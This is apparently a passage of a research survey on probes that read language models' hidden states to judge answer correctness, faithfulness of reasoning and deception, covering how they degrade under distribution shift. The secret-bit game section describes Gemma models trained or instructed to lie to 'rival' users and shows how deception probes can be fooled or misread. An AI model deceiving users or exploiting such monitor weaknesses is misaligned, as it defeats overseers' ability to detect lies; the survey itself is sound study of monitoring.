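| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

By the last row, the probe lost about half of its score on short answers and nearly all of it on long answers. The other methods did no better overall. Of eleven methods that used training data, only one beat sequence probability in any shifted setting on short answers, by 0.59 to 0.57. That method includes sequence probability in its score. With Gemma-2-9B, the middle-layer probe scored lower than sequence probability even in distribution (0.58 against 0.64).

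The decline is uneven. A probe fitted on medical questions did worse than one fitted on summaries, so two question datasets can still have little in common. Scores also varied widely between the test sets behind each average. The Llama probe fitted on MedQUAD scored 0.46 on TriviaQA but only 0.03 on CoQA, which consists of questions asked in a conversation.

### What sequence probability's steady score means

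Sequence probability uses no training data, so its score is the same in every row. The score still varies with the test data. For Llama, it was 0.69 on TriviaQA, 0.45 on CoQA and around zero on the long answers, so the method can still fail on a new kind of input.

Sequence probability may also do well on short answers partly because it is sensitive to length. Perplexity, which adjusts for the number of tokens, scored only 0.20 on the science questions of SciQ, where unadjusted sequence probability scored 0.58. A rambling answer has a low sequence probability and probably also matches a one-word reference poorly. On the other two sets of short answers, the two measures scored the same.

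Sequence probability is itself an internal signal, so ProbeDrift shows a weakness in learned readings of hidden states but doesn't show that prompts work better. It also suggests that internal access isn't always necessary. Stacey and colleagues tested methods that sample several answers to a question and compare them. One of these needs only the text and a separate model to judge how far the answers support each other. On short answers, it scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Gemma, while sequence probability scored 0.57 and 0.64. A customer of a closed model could therefore get a fairly similar score without labelled examples, but would have to generate more answers.

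### Why probes fail on new data

Stacey and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can fail on new data because the information about correctness has moved within the hidden states rather than disappeared, since linear probes fitted separately on each dataset can still do well.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. On trivia, right answers average (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1), while on summaries right answers average (2, 3) and wrong ones (2, 1). A probe fitted on trivia puts all its weight on the first entry. On summaries, it gives right and wrong answers the same average score, although the second entry would separate them. A probe fitted on both kinds of text could use both entries, but it might still fail on a third kind where correctness shows up differently.

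The researchers illustrated the effect by compressing the hidden states to the directions most closely linked to correctness in the training data. On PubMedQA, which has long answers to biomedical questions, the compressed reading's rank correlation with correctness fell from 0.35 in distribution to −0.07 with leave-one-out training. On SciQ, it fell less, from 0.52 to 0.46.

More training data of the same kinds helped little. Quadrupling the number of examples raised the Llama probe's leave-one-out score from 0.36 to 0.40 on a smaller group of three test sets. When the probe was trained on a different task, its score fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many examples, then rose to 0.32 with four times as many. Stacey and colleagues also tested a probe that other researchers had fitted on 10,000 examples, with labels for individual names and facts. It scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02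 on long ones.

Chance also affects the scores. The main results use one training run per probe. When the researchers repeated the training five times on the three test sets, the average score after training on a different task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the single run. The in-distribution score barely changed. Tests under distribution shift therefore need more repeated runs than in-distribution tests, and a single run can make a probe look more robust than it is.

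### Choices that matter only after a shift

Some choices that make little difference in distribution matter a great deal on new data. The table gives PRRs averaged over six models and three test sets.

| Hidden states used | In distribution | Leave one out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
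| Final layer, average of answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The probes differ little in the first column, but after training on a different task, only the first is clearly above chance. This is probably because the final layer has to prepare the next token, so its hidden states depend more on the format of the answer. Averaging should also make the reading less sensitive to the last token. The best layer varies, and for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it was later than the middle.

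The method used to fit a simple probe affected its score, but using a more elaborate probe didn't help. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, scored 0.26 after training on a different task. Solving directly for the weights that best fit the training examples gave 0.05. The direct solution may rely more on chance patterns in those examples.

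The correctness measure used as the training label also affects the results, especially for long answers. With AlignScore for both training and testing, the Llama probe's PRR on PubMedQA fell from 0.39 in distribution to 0.04 with leave-one-out training. With GPT-5 as the judge for both, PRR fell from 0.69 to 0.31, and it was 0.46 after training on a different task. Part of the apparent collapse on long answers may therefore come from AlignScore, which gives low scores to PubMedQA answers that say only "yes" or "no", so a probe can score well by detecting the format.

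The judge isn't a simple solution, however, because a probe trained on its labels did worse than chance in distribution when tested against AlignScore (−0.08). The two measures must therefore disagree a lot about which long answers are good. In a check of 50 pairs of news summaries, one of the researchers agreed more often with the judge than with AlignScore, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. A developer has to decide what a probe should predict before testing whether it still works under a shift, and this is harder when the answer is a paragraph than when it is a name or a date.

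### Falling back on sequence probability

Stacey and colleagues used these results to design Hybrid Back-Off, which relies less on the probe as questions become less familiar. It first measures how far a new example's hidden state is from the centre of the training examples, relative to how widely they spread in each direction. It then ranks this distance among the distances of the N training examples. If r is the rank, with 1 the closest, the probe's weight w and the final uncertainty score U are

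$$R = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad w = \max(0,\; 0.5 - R), \qquad U = w\,U_{\text{probe}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{seq}}$$

U_probe and U_seq are the uncertainty scores from the probe and from sequence probability, converted to ranks so that they share a scale. With 1,800 training examples, a new example that ranks 360th has an R of about 0.2, so the probe gets 30% of the weight. An example that ranks 1,200th has an R of about 0.67, so sequence probability gets all the weight.

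For Llama's short answers, the method scored 0.66 in distribution and 0.61 with leave-one-out training, better than either of its parts. In the other three settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, because it had stopped using the probe. The method avoids the damage from a bad probe but doesn't make the probe work on new data. Even when new examples are as typical as the training ones, the probe's average weight is only one eighth.

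The method depends on a good fallback. On long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance, the method's in-distribution score for Llama was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. The method also ranks uncertainty scores across the whole test set, so a developer scoring questions as they arrive would need a stored set of earlier answers for comparison.

### Transfer between formats and to longer texts

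*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal reading on seven datasets, grouped into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The researchers fitted linear probes and tested them on the dataset they were fitted on, on another dataset in the same group, and on a different group. The table gives AUROCs for four of the readings. The first results column averages five models, and the other two come from a single run with Qwen3-8B.

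| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

Internal variance consists of only three numbers. Two describe how widely the hidden states of different layers scatter, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities. On familiar data, a probe using these numbers does worse than one using the full hidden states, but its performance hardly drops on a new format. This may be because a probe with fewer inputs has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

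One of the three numbers, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.529 on the same dataset and 0.661 on a different group, though a shift shouldn't make a signal better. Srey and colleagues explain that the direction of its relationship with correctness is unstable. Probes fitted on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, so a probe from another dataset could have the right direction by chance. The same kind of chance may explain some of internal variance's apparent robustness. With Gemma-3-12B, the order of the readings also changed substantially.

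Token probability did much worse in Srey and colleagues' study than in ProbeDrift. Srey and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the tokens, whereas ProbeDrift multiplied them. The answers in their study also included fixed phrases such as "Answer: B", which are easy to predict whether or not B is right. ProbeDrift therefore doesn't show that sequence probability is robust in general.

The researchers also tried a much larger shift. They pooled about 7,000 labelled answers from the seven datasets, fitted probes, and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. These are the average AUROCs over eight subject areas:

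| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy, no labels | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, no labels | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The probe on the last hidden state kept only a little useful information. The probe on internal variance did much better for Qwen and Llama, but no better than entropy, which is one of its three inputs, so the labelled answers seem to have added nothing there.

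A probe fitted on 256 claims from Qwen's short biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from the same collection, but 0.647 on a second collection about different people. The prompt also changed, from "Tell me a paragraph bio of" to "Tell me a bio of", and so did the grading. The grading model checked the first collection's claims against reference material but had none for the second. It marked 33% of claims as correct in the first collection and 67% in the second. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore come from the change in grading rather than from a failure of the probe to transfer.

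Srey and colleagues also had a different model read the finished text and fitted probes to that model's internals. For claims written by Qwen3-8B, a combination of three probes on the smaller Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.673 for the same combination on Qwen3-8B itself. At least in this test, the useful information wasn't confined to the model that wrote the text. But the choice of reader matters, since a probe on Gemma's attention did worse than chance on Qwen's text, with an AUROC of 0.441.

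The same study tests how step-by-step prompts affect trained probes, which Cheng and colleagues left out of their own tests of such prompts. On multiple-choice questions, probes were generally weakest when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, and asking for longer reasoning partly restored their performance. On competition mathematics with Gemma, reasoning improved both the answers and the probes. The comparison doesn't appear to measure the further shift that occurs when a developer fits a probe on direct answers and later adds a step-by-step instruction.

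### Testing detectors of unfaithful reasoning

ProbeDrift and the factorised study by Srey and colleagues mostly concern short factual answers or claims in descriptive texts. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that assess whether a reasoning trace is faithful. Its test protocol, FaithShift, starts with 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning. It creates variants by rewording a trace, reordering steps, translating the text or changing the model, among other things. A reliable detector should give the same result before and after a change that shouldn't affect faithfulness.

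SIFT, the researchers' own detector, tracks hidden states across layers and reasoning steps. Its training penalises rules that work only for some kinds of variant, and it abstains on traces unlike those it was trained on. The table gives AUROCs for SIFT and four of the other five detectors.

| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a planted cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
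| Response to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Attention stability | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Mohammad and colleagues report drops of at least 0.15 for every existing detector, but the hidden-state probe dropped that much only when the language changed between English and Turkish. It lost 0.09 on a new subject and 0.11 on a new model. The first two detectors, which need only the model's text and behaviour, did best on familiar data but worse than the hidden-state probe after every shift. This supports the robustness claim, although neither detector works by asking the model about its own reasoning.

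The hidden-state probe also gave a different verdict after 25% of the harmless changes, and SIFT did after 10%. To find out how much of this instability was due to chance, the researchers trained each detector four times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They conclude that over 80% of the instability comes from the seeds and less than 20% from the shift.

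Their figures support this for only one detector, the one based on attention stability, whose verdict changed in 28.2% of cases. They attribute 23.2 points of that to the seeds. For SIFT, the seeds account for 27% of the changes, and for the other four detectors exactly 30%. Four identical shares would be surprising if the researchers had measured each one separately. On these numbers, the shift causes most of the instability in five of the six detectors. Training a detector several times is still sensible, but it wouldn't remove most of the instability.

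Averaging four trained copies of a simpler detector almost matched SIFT. The ensemble reached 0.71, compared with a reported 0.72 for SIFT, on a score that combines stability, sensitivity to real changes in faithfulness and the share of traces judged. But SIFT judged only 49% of the traces, and the paper's formula multiplies the score by that share, so SIFT's score can't exceed 0.49. The comparison in which both judged 70% of the traces is more credible. SIFT scored 0.64 and the ensemble 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance.

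Another reason to treat the study's results with caution is that it reports SIFT's accuracy on Claude 3 and GPT-4o, whose interfaces don't provide the hidden states SIFT needs. It is unclear what the detector read in those cases.

### Probes in deployed products

A product has to handle shifts that a benchmark may leave out, such as a user pasting in a very long document. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training probes for Google's Gemini models on such inputs. The hidden states of long texts are too large for all the training data to fit in the processors' memory at once. The software therefore loads the data in portions that mix short and long inputs, and takes data from the different training sets in turn, so that the mix stays steady during training. These changes made training on long inputs stable and increased processor utilization about fivefold.

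Saving the hidden states on disk also lets the developers fit probes on a small set of machines, without the much larger system needed to run a full Gemini model. This makes it cheaper to refit a probe when users' inputs change, which may be more practical than looking for one that never needs refitting. But the developers still have to notice the change and then get labelled examples of the new inputs. These engineering details don't show how accurate a probe remains between updates.

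### The missing comparison with prompts

None of the shift tests in ProbeDrift, the factorised study or *SIFT* includes a prompt-based baseline. The untrained methods in ProbeDrift and the factorised study use token probabilities or repeated answers, and the text-based detectors in *SIFT* look for planted cues or edit the reasoning. These tests can show that a probe gets worse on new data, but not whether asking the model would have been better.

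The closest evidence comes from Xi and colleagues and from Sarfati and colleagues, whose probes stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on new factual and forecasting questions. The trivia probe, however, was not better calibrated than stated confidence in mathematics. Xi and colleagues' results on factual questions are compatible with ProbeDrift, because moving from one set of short factual questions to another is a much smaller change than moving from summaries to trivia.

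A fair comparison would give the prompt the same preparation as the probe. If a hospital wanted to use a probe trained on trivia on medical questions, the researcher would choose the best of several confidence prompts on the trivia questions, rescale the stated confidence with the same trivia labels, and then apply both methods to the medical questions without further changes. Rescaled confidence might fail there too, as it did in Xi and colleagues' tests, but it could still rank the answers well. The comparison would be most useful for long answers, because sequence probability and the probes under distribution shift were both close to chance on these in ProbeDrift, and even a mediocre prompt might do better.

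## Whether an internal signal measures what it is taken to measure

A probe learns whatever in the hidden states predicts its training labels. If two properties always occur together in the training examples, high accuracy on similar examples can't show which one the probe learned. Correctness probes have this problem because easy questions and right answers mostly occur together. Stacey and colleagues found with ProbeDrift that probes can also fail on new data even though the information remains in the hidden states. One possible reason is that the probe tracked something else from the start.

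### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate this problem. The system message gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
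| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt defines which letter stands for 0 and which for 1. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't find the answer by predicting a particular letter.

A probe fitted on ally trials to detect lies can't separate the truth from the prescribed answer. The model answers honestly on those trials, so the secret bit used as the label always equals the prescribed answer. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training examples and labels, so they would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Collecting more ally trials wouldn't help, nor would testing the probe on held-out ally trials.

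On rival trials, the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial with a secret bit of 0. As a measure of the truth, the probe has an AUROC of

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0, so the two groups of trials change places:

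$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1)$$

In any pair, s₁ is larger, s₀ is larger, or they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, suppose the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 on two trials with a bit of 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 on two trials with a bit of 0. The trial with a bit of 1 has the higher score in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

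This equation follows from the labels alone, so it holds for every model and isn't evidence about any of them. But it does affect how to interpret an AUROC below 0.5. According to Jayabahu, two earlier studies reported values of about 0.37 for deception probes, one after reinforcement learning and one with prompts that called for deception. Such a score could mean that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it, but it would also result if the model still represented the truth and the probe had learned to detect the prescribed answer. Jayabahu does not claim that this explains the earlier results, which come from different tasks.

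### Adding rival trials

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival in the evaluation, then fitted probes to the final layer's hidden state just before the answer. On rival trials, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three, so a linear probe could still read the secret bit from the hidden states.

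The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first had about 350. Extra ally trials could not have separated the two labels, so the rival trials are a more likely reason for the improvement than the larger training set. However, Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers of examples.

Reversing the ally-trained probe's scores would change its result on rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994. But a developer without labelled rival trials would have no reason to reverse them, and the reversed probe would misclassify ally trials.

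The result also depends on the layer. At earlier layers, the ally-trained probe reached 1.000 on rival trials too, and its scores reversed only in later layers. Jayabahu cites similar results from Mallen and colleagues (2024), who found that probes on middle layers usually track the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, while probes on later layers sometimes track the model's output instead.

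Training on ally trials doesn't always produce a reversed probe. In two other runs, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the model learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit. A fixed answer is wrong about half of the time, which is why these models seemed to lie to about half of the rivals. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. Either outcome fits the training labels, so the developer can't know which to expect.

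### Lies and instructions to lie

The same confusion can affect deception probes trained in a more usual way. Researchers often give a model an honest instruction and a deceptive one, and fit a probe to tell which of the two was in the prompt. They then use the probe to detect lies, although its label describes the instruction and not the answer. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common and every question is one where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

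$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\bigr]$$

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction correctly indicated whether the answer was a lie in 78.5% of cases. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, which raised this agreement to 100%, and no amount of such data could show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie. When the deceptive instruction was only a hint, Gemma lied in 3.8% of cases and the agreement fell to 51.9%, so a probe that identified the hint perfectly would be almost useless for detecting lies.

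A developer can compute γ from the model's answers alone, before fitting any probe, but γ needs careful interpretation. Jayabahu also inserted ready-made responses that stated no value for the bit, so none of them contained a lie. A probe could still identify the instruction with an AUROC of at least 0.989, or between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials with newly worded instructions. It would have been mistaken for a successful deception probe.

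### Refitting a probe for each prompt

Researchers who compare prompts often fit a new probe for each one. A difference between the scores may then come from the hidden states or from the probes.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, without training it on the game, using 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on a reference wording and kept it frozen, then compared it on each of the other 14 wordings with a probe refitted on that wording's ally trials. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

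The gap was largest with one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual check could not have shown which one to trust. How often the model lied doesn't explain the low score, because with another wording it lied to almost the same share of rivals (80.3% against 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

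The frozen probe still worked even though the hidden states differed between wordings. A developer with only the refitted results might instead conclude that one wording had made the model represent the truth backwards.

A comparison of prompts should report results for both frozen and refitted probes. A frozen probe tests whether an existing linear reading still works, while a refitted probe tests whether the new hidden states allow any linear reading. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit itself, the AUROC for the reward-trained Gemma model fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000.

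### What the game leaves open

The game's most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit perfectly may be reading a copy of the input, which is much easier than detecting a truth that the model has to infer. The bit was already readable at layer 4 of 42.

The harder version of the game partly addresses this. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. When a system message told Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals in this version, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, so it can't simply have read a copy of the prompt. But the models in this version lied to only some of the rivals, and three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train one that lied to rivals and told allies the truth failed. The main result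 has therefore not been reproduced when the model has to infer the bit.

Every answer in the game is also a single letter, so it is unclear how the results apply to a long reasoning trace. The remedy requires labelled examples of lying, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

A probe that measures the right property may not measure anything the model uses. At the strengths Jayabahu tried, steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that ranked the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to lie, steering along the same kind of direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals with a bit of 1 only from 36.5% to 52.4%. Steering along the ally-trained direction, which was a worse measure of the truth, varied it from 16.1% to 92.9%. The steering added the same push on every trial, so it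 may have favoured one answer regardless of the bit, but the direction that measured the truth better still did not give better control over the answers.

### Copying part of a hidden state

A probe may pick up a property that merely correlates with the one it is meant to measure. One remedy is to use only features that cause the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that such features should remain informative when irrelevant details of a question change, as long as the model keeps solving the task in the same way.

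Their method starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. In the PriceTag task, a prompt asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model might check the price against the lower bound, then the upper bound, and answer "yes" if it passes both. The researchers then look for the part of a hidden state that holds the result of each check.

They find it with interchange interventions. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare the idea to debugging. A programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same line, copies a variable from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. If its output changes as expected, the variable controls the output. In a language model, the copied variable is a set of directions in the hidden state:

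$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The base is the run that the software changes, and the source is the run it copies from. The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. If a hidden state had only two entries and R selected the first, a base of (1, 5) and a source of (4, 2) would give (4, 5), with the first entry from the source and the second from the base.

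For PriceTag, suppose the base question is whether $5 lies between $3 and $8, and the model answers yes. The source question is whether $9 lies between $2 and $6, and $9 is above the upper bound. If R holds the result of the upper-bound check, copying R from the source run to the base run should change the model's answer to no, although the correct answer is still yes.

Software adjusts R on thousands of question pairs until the copied part changes the answers as the hypothesis predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the copied part changes the answer as predicted.

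### Two scores from one mechanism

Huang and colleagues turn this mechanism into two scores for the reliability of an answer. Counterfactual simulation uses the question under test as the source and copies its variable into k base questions that the model answered correctly:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\,[\,\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*}\,]$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer to base question i after the copying, and y* is the answer the hypothesis predicts. If the $9 question changes 15 of 16 base answers as predicted, it scores 0.94. If an oddly worded question changes only 9 of 16 as predicted, it scores 0.56, which suggests the model may not be using its usual procedure for that question. The method infers the expected value of the variable from the question or from the model's own answer, so it needs no answer key for new questions.

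Value probing avoids the extra runs. A linear classifier reads the relevant part of the hidden state and gives a probability for each value v that the variable can have. The score is the largest of these:

$$\mathrm{VP} = \max_{v}\; p(v \mid R^{\top}h)$$

If the classifier gives a 97% probability that the price passed the check, the score is 0.97; at 55%, it is 0.55. An ordinary correctness probe learns from examples of right and wrong answers, but this classifier learns the value of the variable from right answers only. That helps when a model rarely makes mistakes on the available data.

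Both scores measure how clearly the model has computed a variable, but a clear result can still be wrong. If the hidden state unambiguously represents $9 as less than $6, the copied value will reliably control the base answers and the classifier will be confident. These methods should therefore detect uncertainty and a breakdown of the usual procedure more easily than an error that is clearly represented.

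### Five tasks, ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides PriceTag, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, give the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They changed each task in two ways that made the model less accurate but left the required procedure the same. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

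The table gives AUROCs for one change per task. "Token probability" is the best of four versions. The ordinary probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

| Task and change | Token probability | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
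| Cities, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The paper reports an average AUROC gain over earlier methods of 13.84%, which seems to mean percentage points. The method had no general advantage on familiar questions, where the ordinary probe scored higher on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and on Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919). A developer who tested only familiar questions would therefore have chosen the ordinary probe, whose score fell more after the change.

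Most of the gain comes from counterfactual simulation. Averaged over all ten changes, value probing scored 0.745, only slightly above the simplest token-probability score (0.723) and the ordinary probe (0.714). A correctness probe fitted to the part of the model that holds the causal variable averaged 0.781. Probing the right location therefore helped somewhat, but on MMLU and Harry Potter that location was the end of the prompt, which the ordinary probe also uses. When the Harry Potter passages were longer, the best token-probability score was 0.931, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.860.

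Control over the answer was also not enough for a feature to predict whether the answer was correct. Some parts of the earlier layers controlled the answer reliably but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes the variables in those parts correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

Counterfactual simulation also needs more preparation than a prompt. Researchers must know roughly how the model solves the task, and they must run it on every base question for each new score. For MMLU, whose questions range from algebra to law, the only known procedure common to the questions was selecting an option, and the gains were small. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model produces a long reasoning trace. The study also left out stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether asking the model how confident it was would have worked as well.

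### Judging program code

Campos and colleagues applied the same methods to code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote solutions to programming problems, then judged each solution of their own with a single "Yes" or "No". Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on working and on failing programs, was only 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust.

The researchers looked for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. If the copied part comes from a solution the model accepted, the model should accept the base solution too. They used 16 base solutions for counterfactual simulation. They trained each method on problems in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on all three languages. They also tested whether it transferred between LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use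 software libraries. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict was right.

| Model and method | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: verdict probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder: ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder: counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
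| Qwen3-Coder: value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss: verdict probability | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss: ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss: counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss: value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, value probing beat the verdict's token probability by about 0.09. It beat the best method without a causal feature by less, 0.042 with a margin of error of 0.021, but this lead held in all three splits of the problems that the researchers tried. On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Changing the benchmark hurt performance more than changing the language. All of Qwen3-Coder's trained methods fell below 0.5 when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and in the other direction the causal methods did only slightly better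 than the verdict's token probability.

A control experiment supports the causal explanation for Qwen3-Coder. Value probes on the learned directions scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in new languages, while probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so using fewer numbers doesn't explain the gain. The interventions added nothing here, since value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation with much less computation. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that value probing did far worse than counterfactual simulation.

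In gpt-oss, the copied part produced the intended verdict in 91–95% of cases at layers 17 to 21, but value probes on it scored 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than random directions. At two earlier layers, where the copying worked in only 54–64% of cases, the value probes scored between 0.56 and 0.68. A direction that carries a firm "Yes" or "No" can determine the verdict completely and still reveal little about whether it is correct. Signals therefore need to be tested on labelled examples even when interventions on them succeed.

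The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself worked. Campos and colleagues found another probe that predicted this accurately, but mainly because it had learned which problems the model can solve. They fitted it to the hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, it had an AUROC of 0.891 in familiar languages, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the model's assessment of the finished program. Among solutions to the same problem, however, its AUROC was 0.514, which is practically chance.

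The study includes one comparison with ordinary written reasoning. On 498 programs, letting gpt-oss reason before its verdict raised the AUROC of its "Yes" probability from 0.68 to 0.73 as a predictor of whether the program worked. Campos and colleagues point out that this is still below the trained internal methods, but that holds only for languages used in training, where those methods scored between 0.76 and 0.86. In new languages, the best of them reached only 0.71 over all the programs, so written reasoning was at least competitive there. Written reasoning also took far more computation, with a typical trace of about 1,100 tokens per program.

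### Reading errors from another model

If an internal signal reflected something that only the model that wrote the text could supply, reading a different model should work much worse. Srey and colleagues tested this on the claims in longer texts from their transfer experiment. They ran text written by Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B through a second model and applied probes fitted to the second model's own answers to benchmark questions.

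The table gives the AUROC for predicting which claims were correct, averaged over eight subject areas. The layer-by-layer probabilities are the ten highest token probabilities that each layer's hidden state would produce if that layer were the last.

| What the probe reads | Qwen3-8B's text: Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B's text: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B's text: Gemma | Gemma's text: Gemma | Gemma's text: Qwen3-4B | Gemma's text: Qwen3-8B |
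|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.559 |
| Attention to the prompt | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.441 | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| Layer-by-layer probabilities | 0.687 | 0.678 | 0.642 | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.630 |
| Internal variance | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.643 | 0.591 | 0.629 | 0.617 |

The internals of the much smaller Qwen3-4B predicted Qwen3-8B's errors about as well as Qwen3-8B's own internals did. For Gemma's text, the internals of both Qwen models mostly predicted errors better than Gemma's own. Gemma's internals were worse at predicting errors in Qwen's text, especially when the probe used attention. Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of one to one and a half points in each average.

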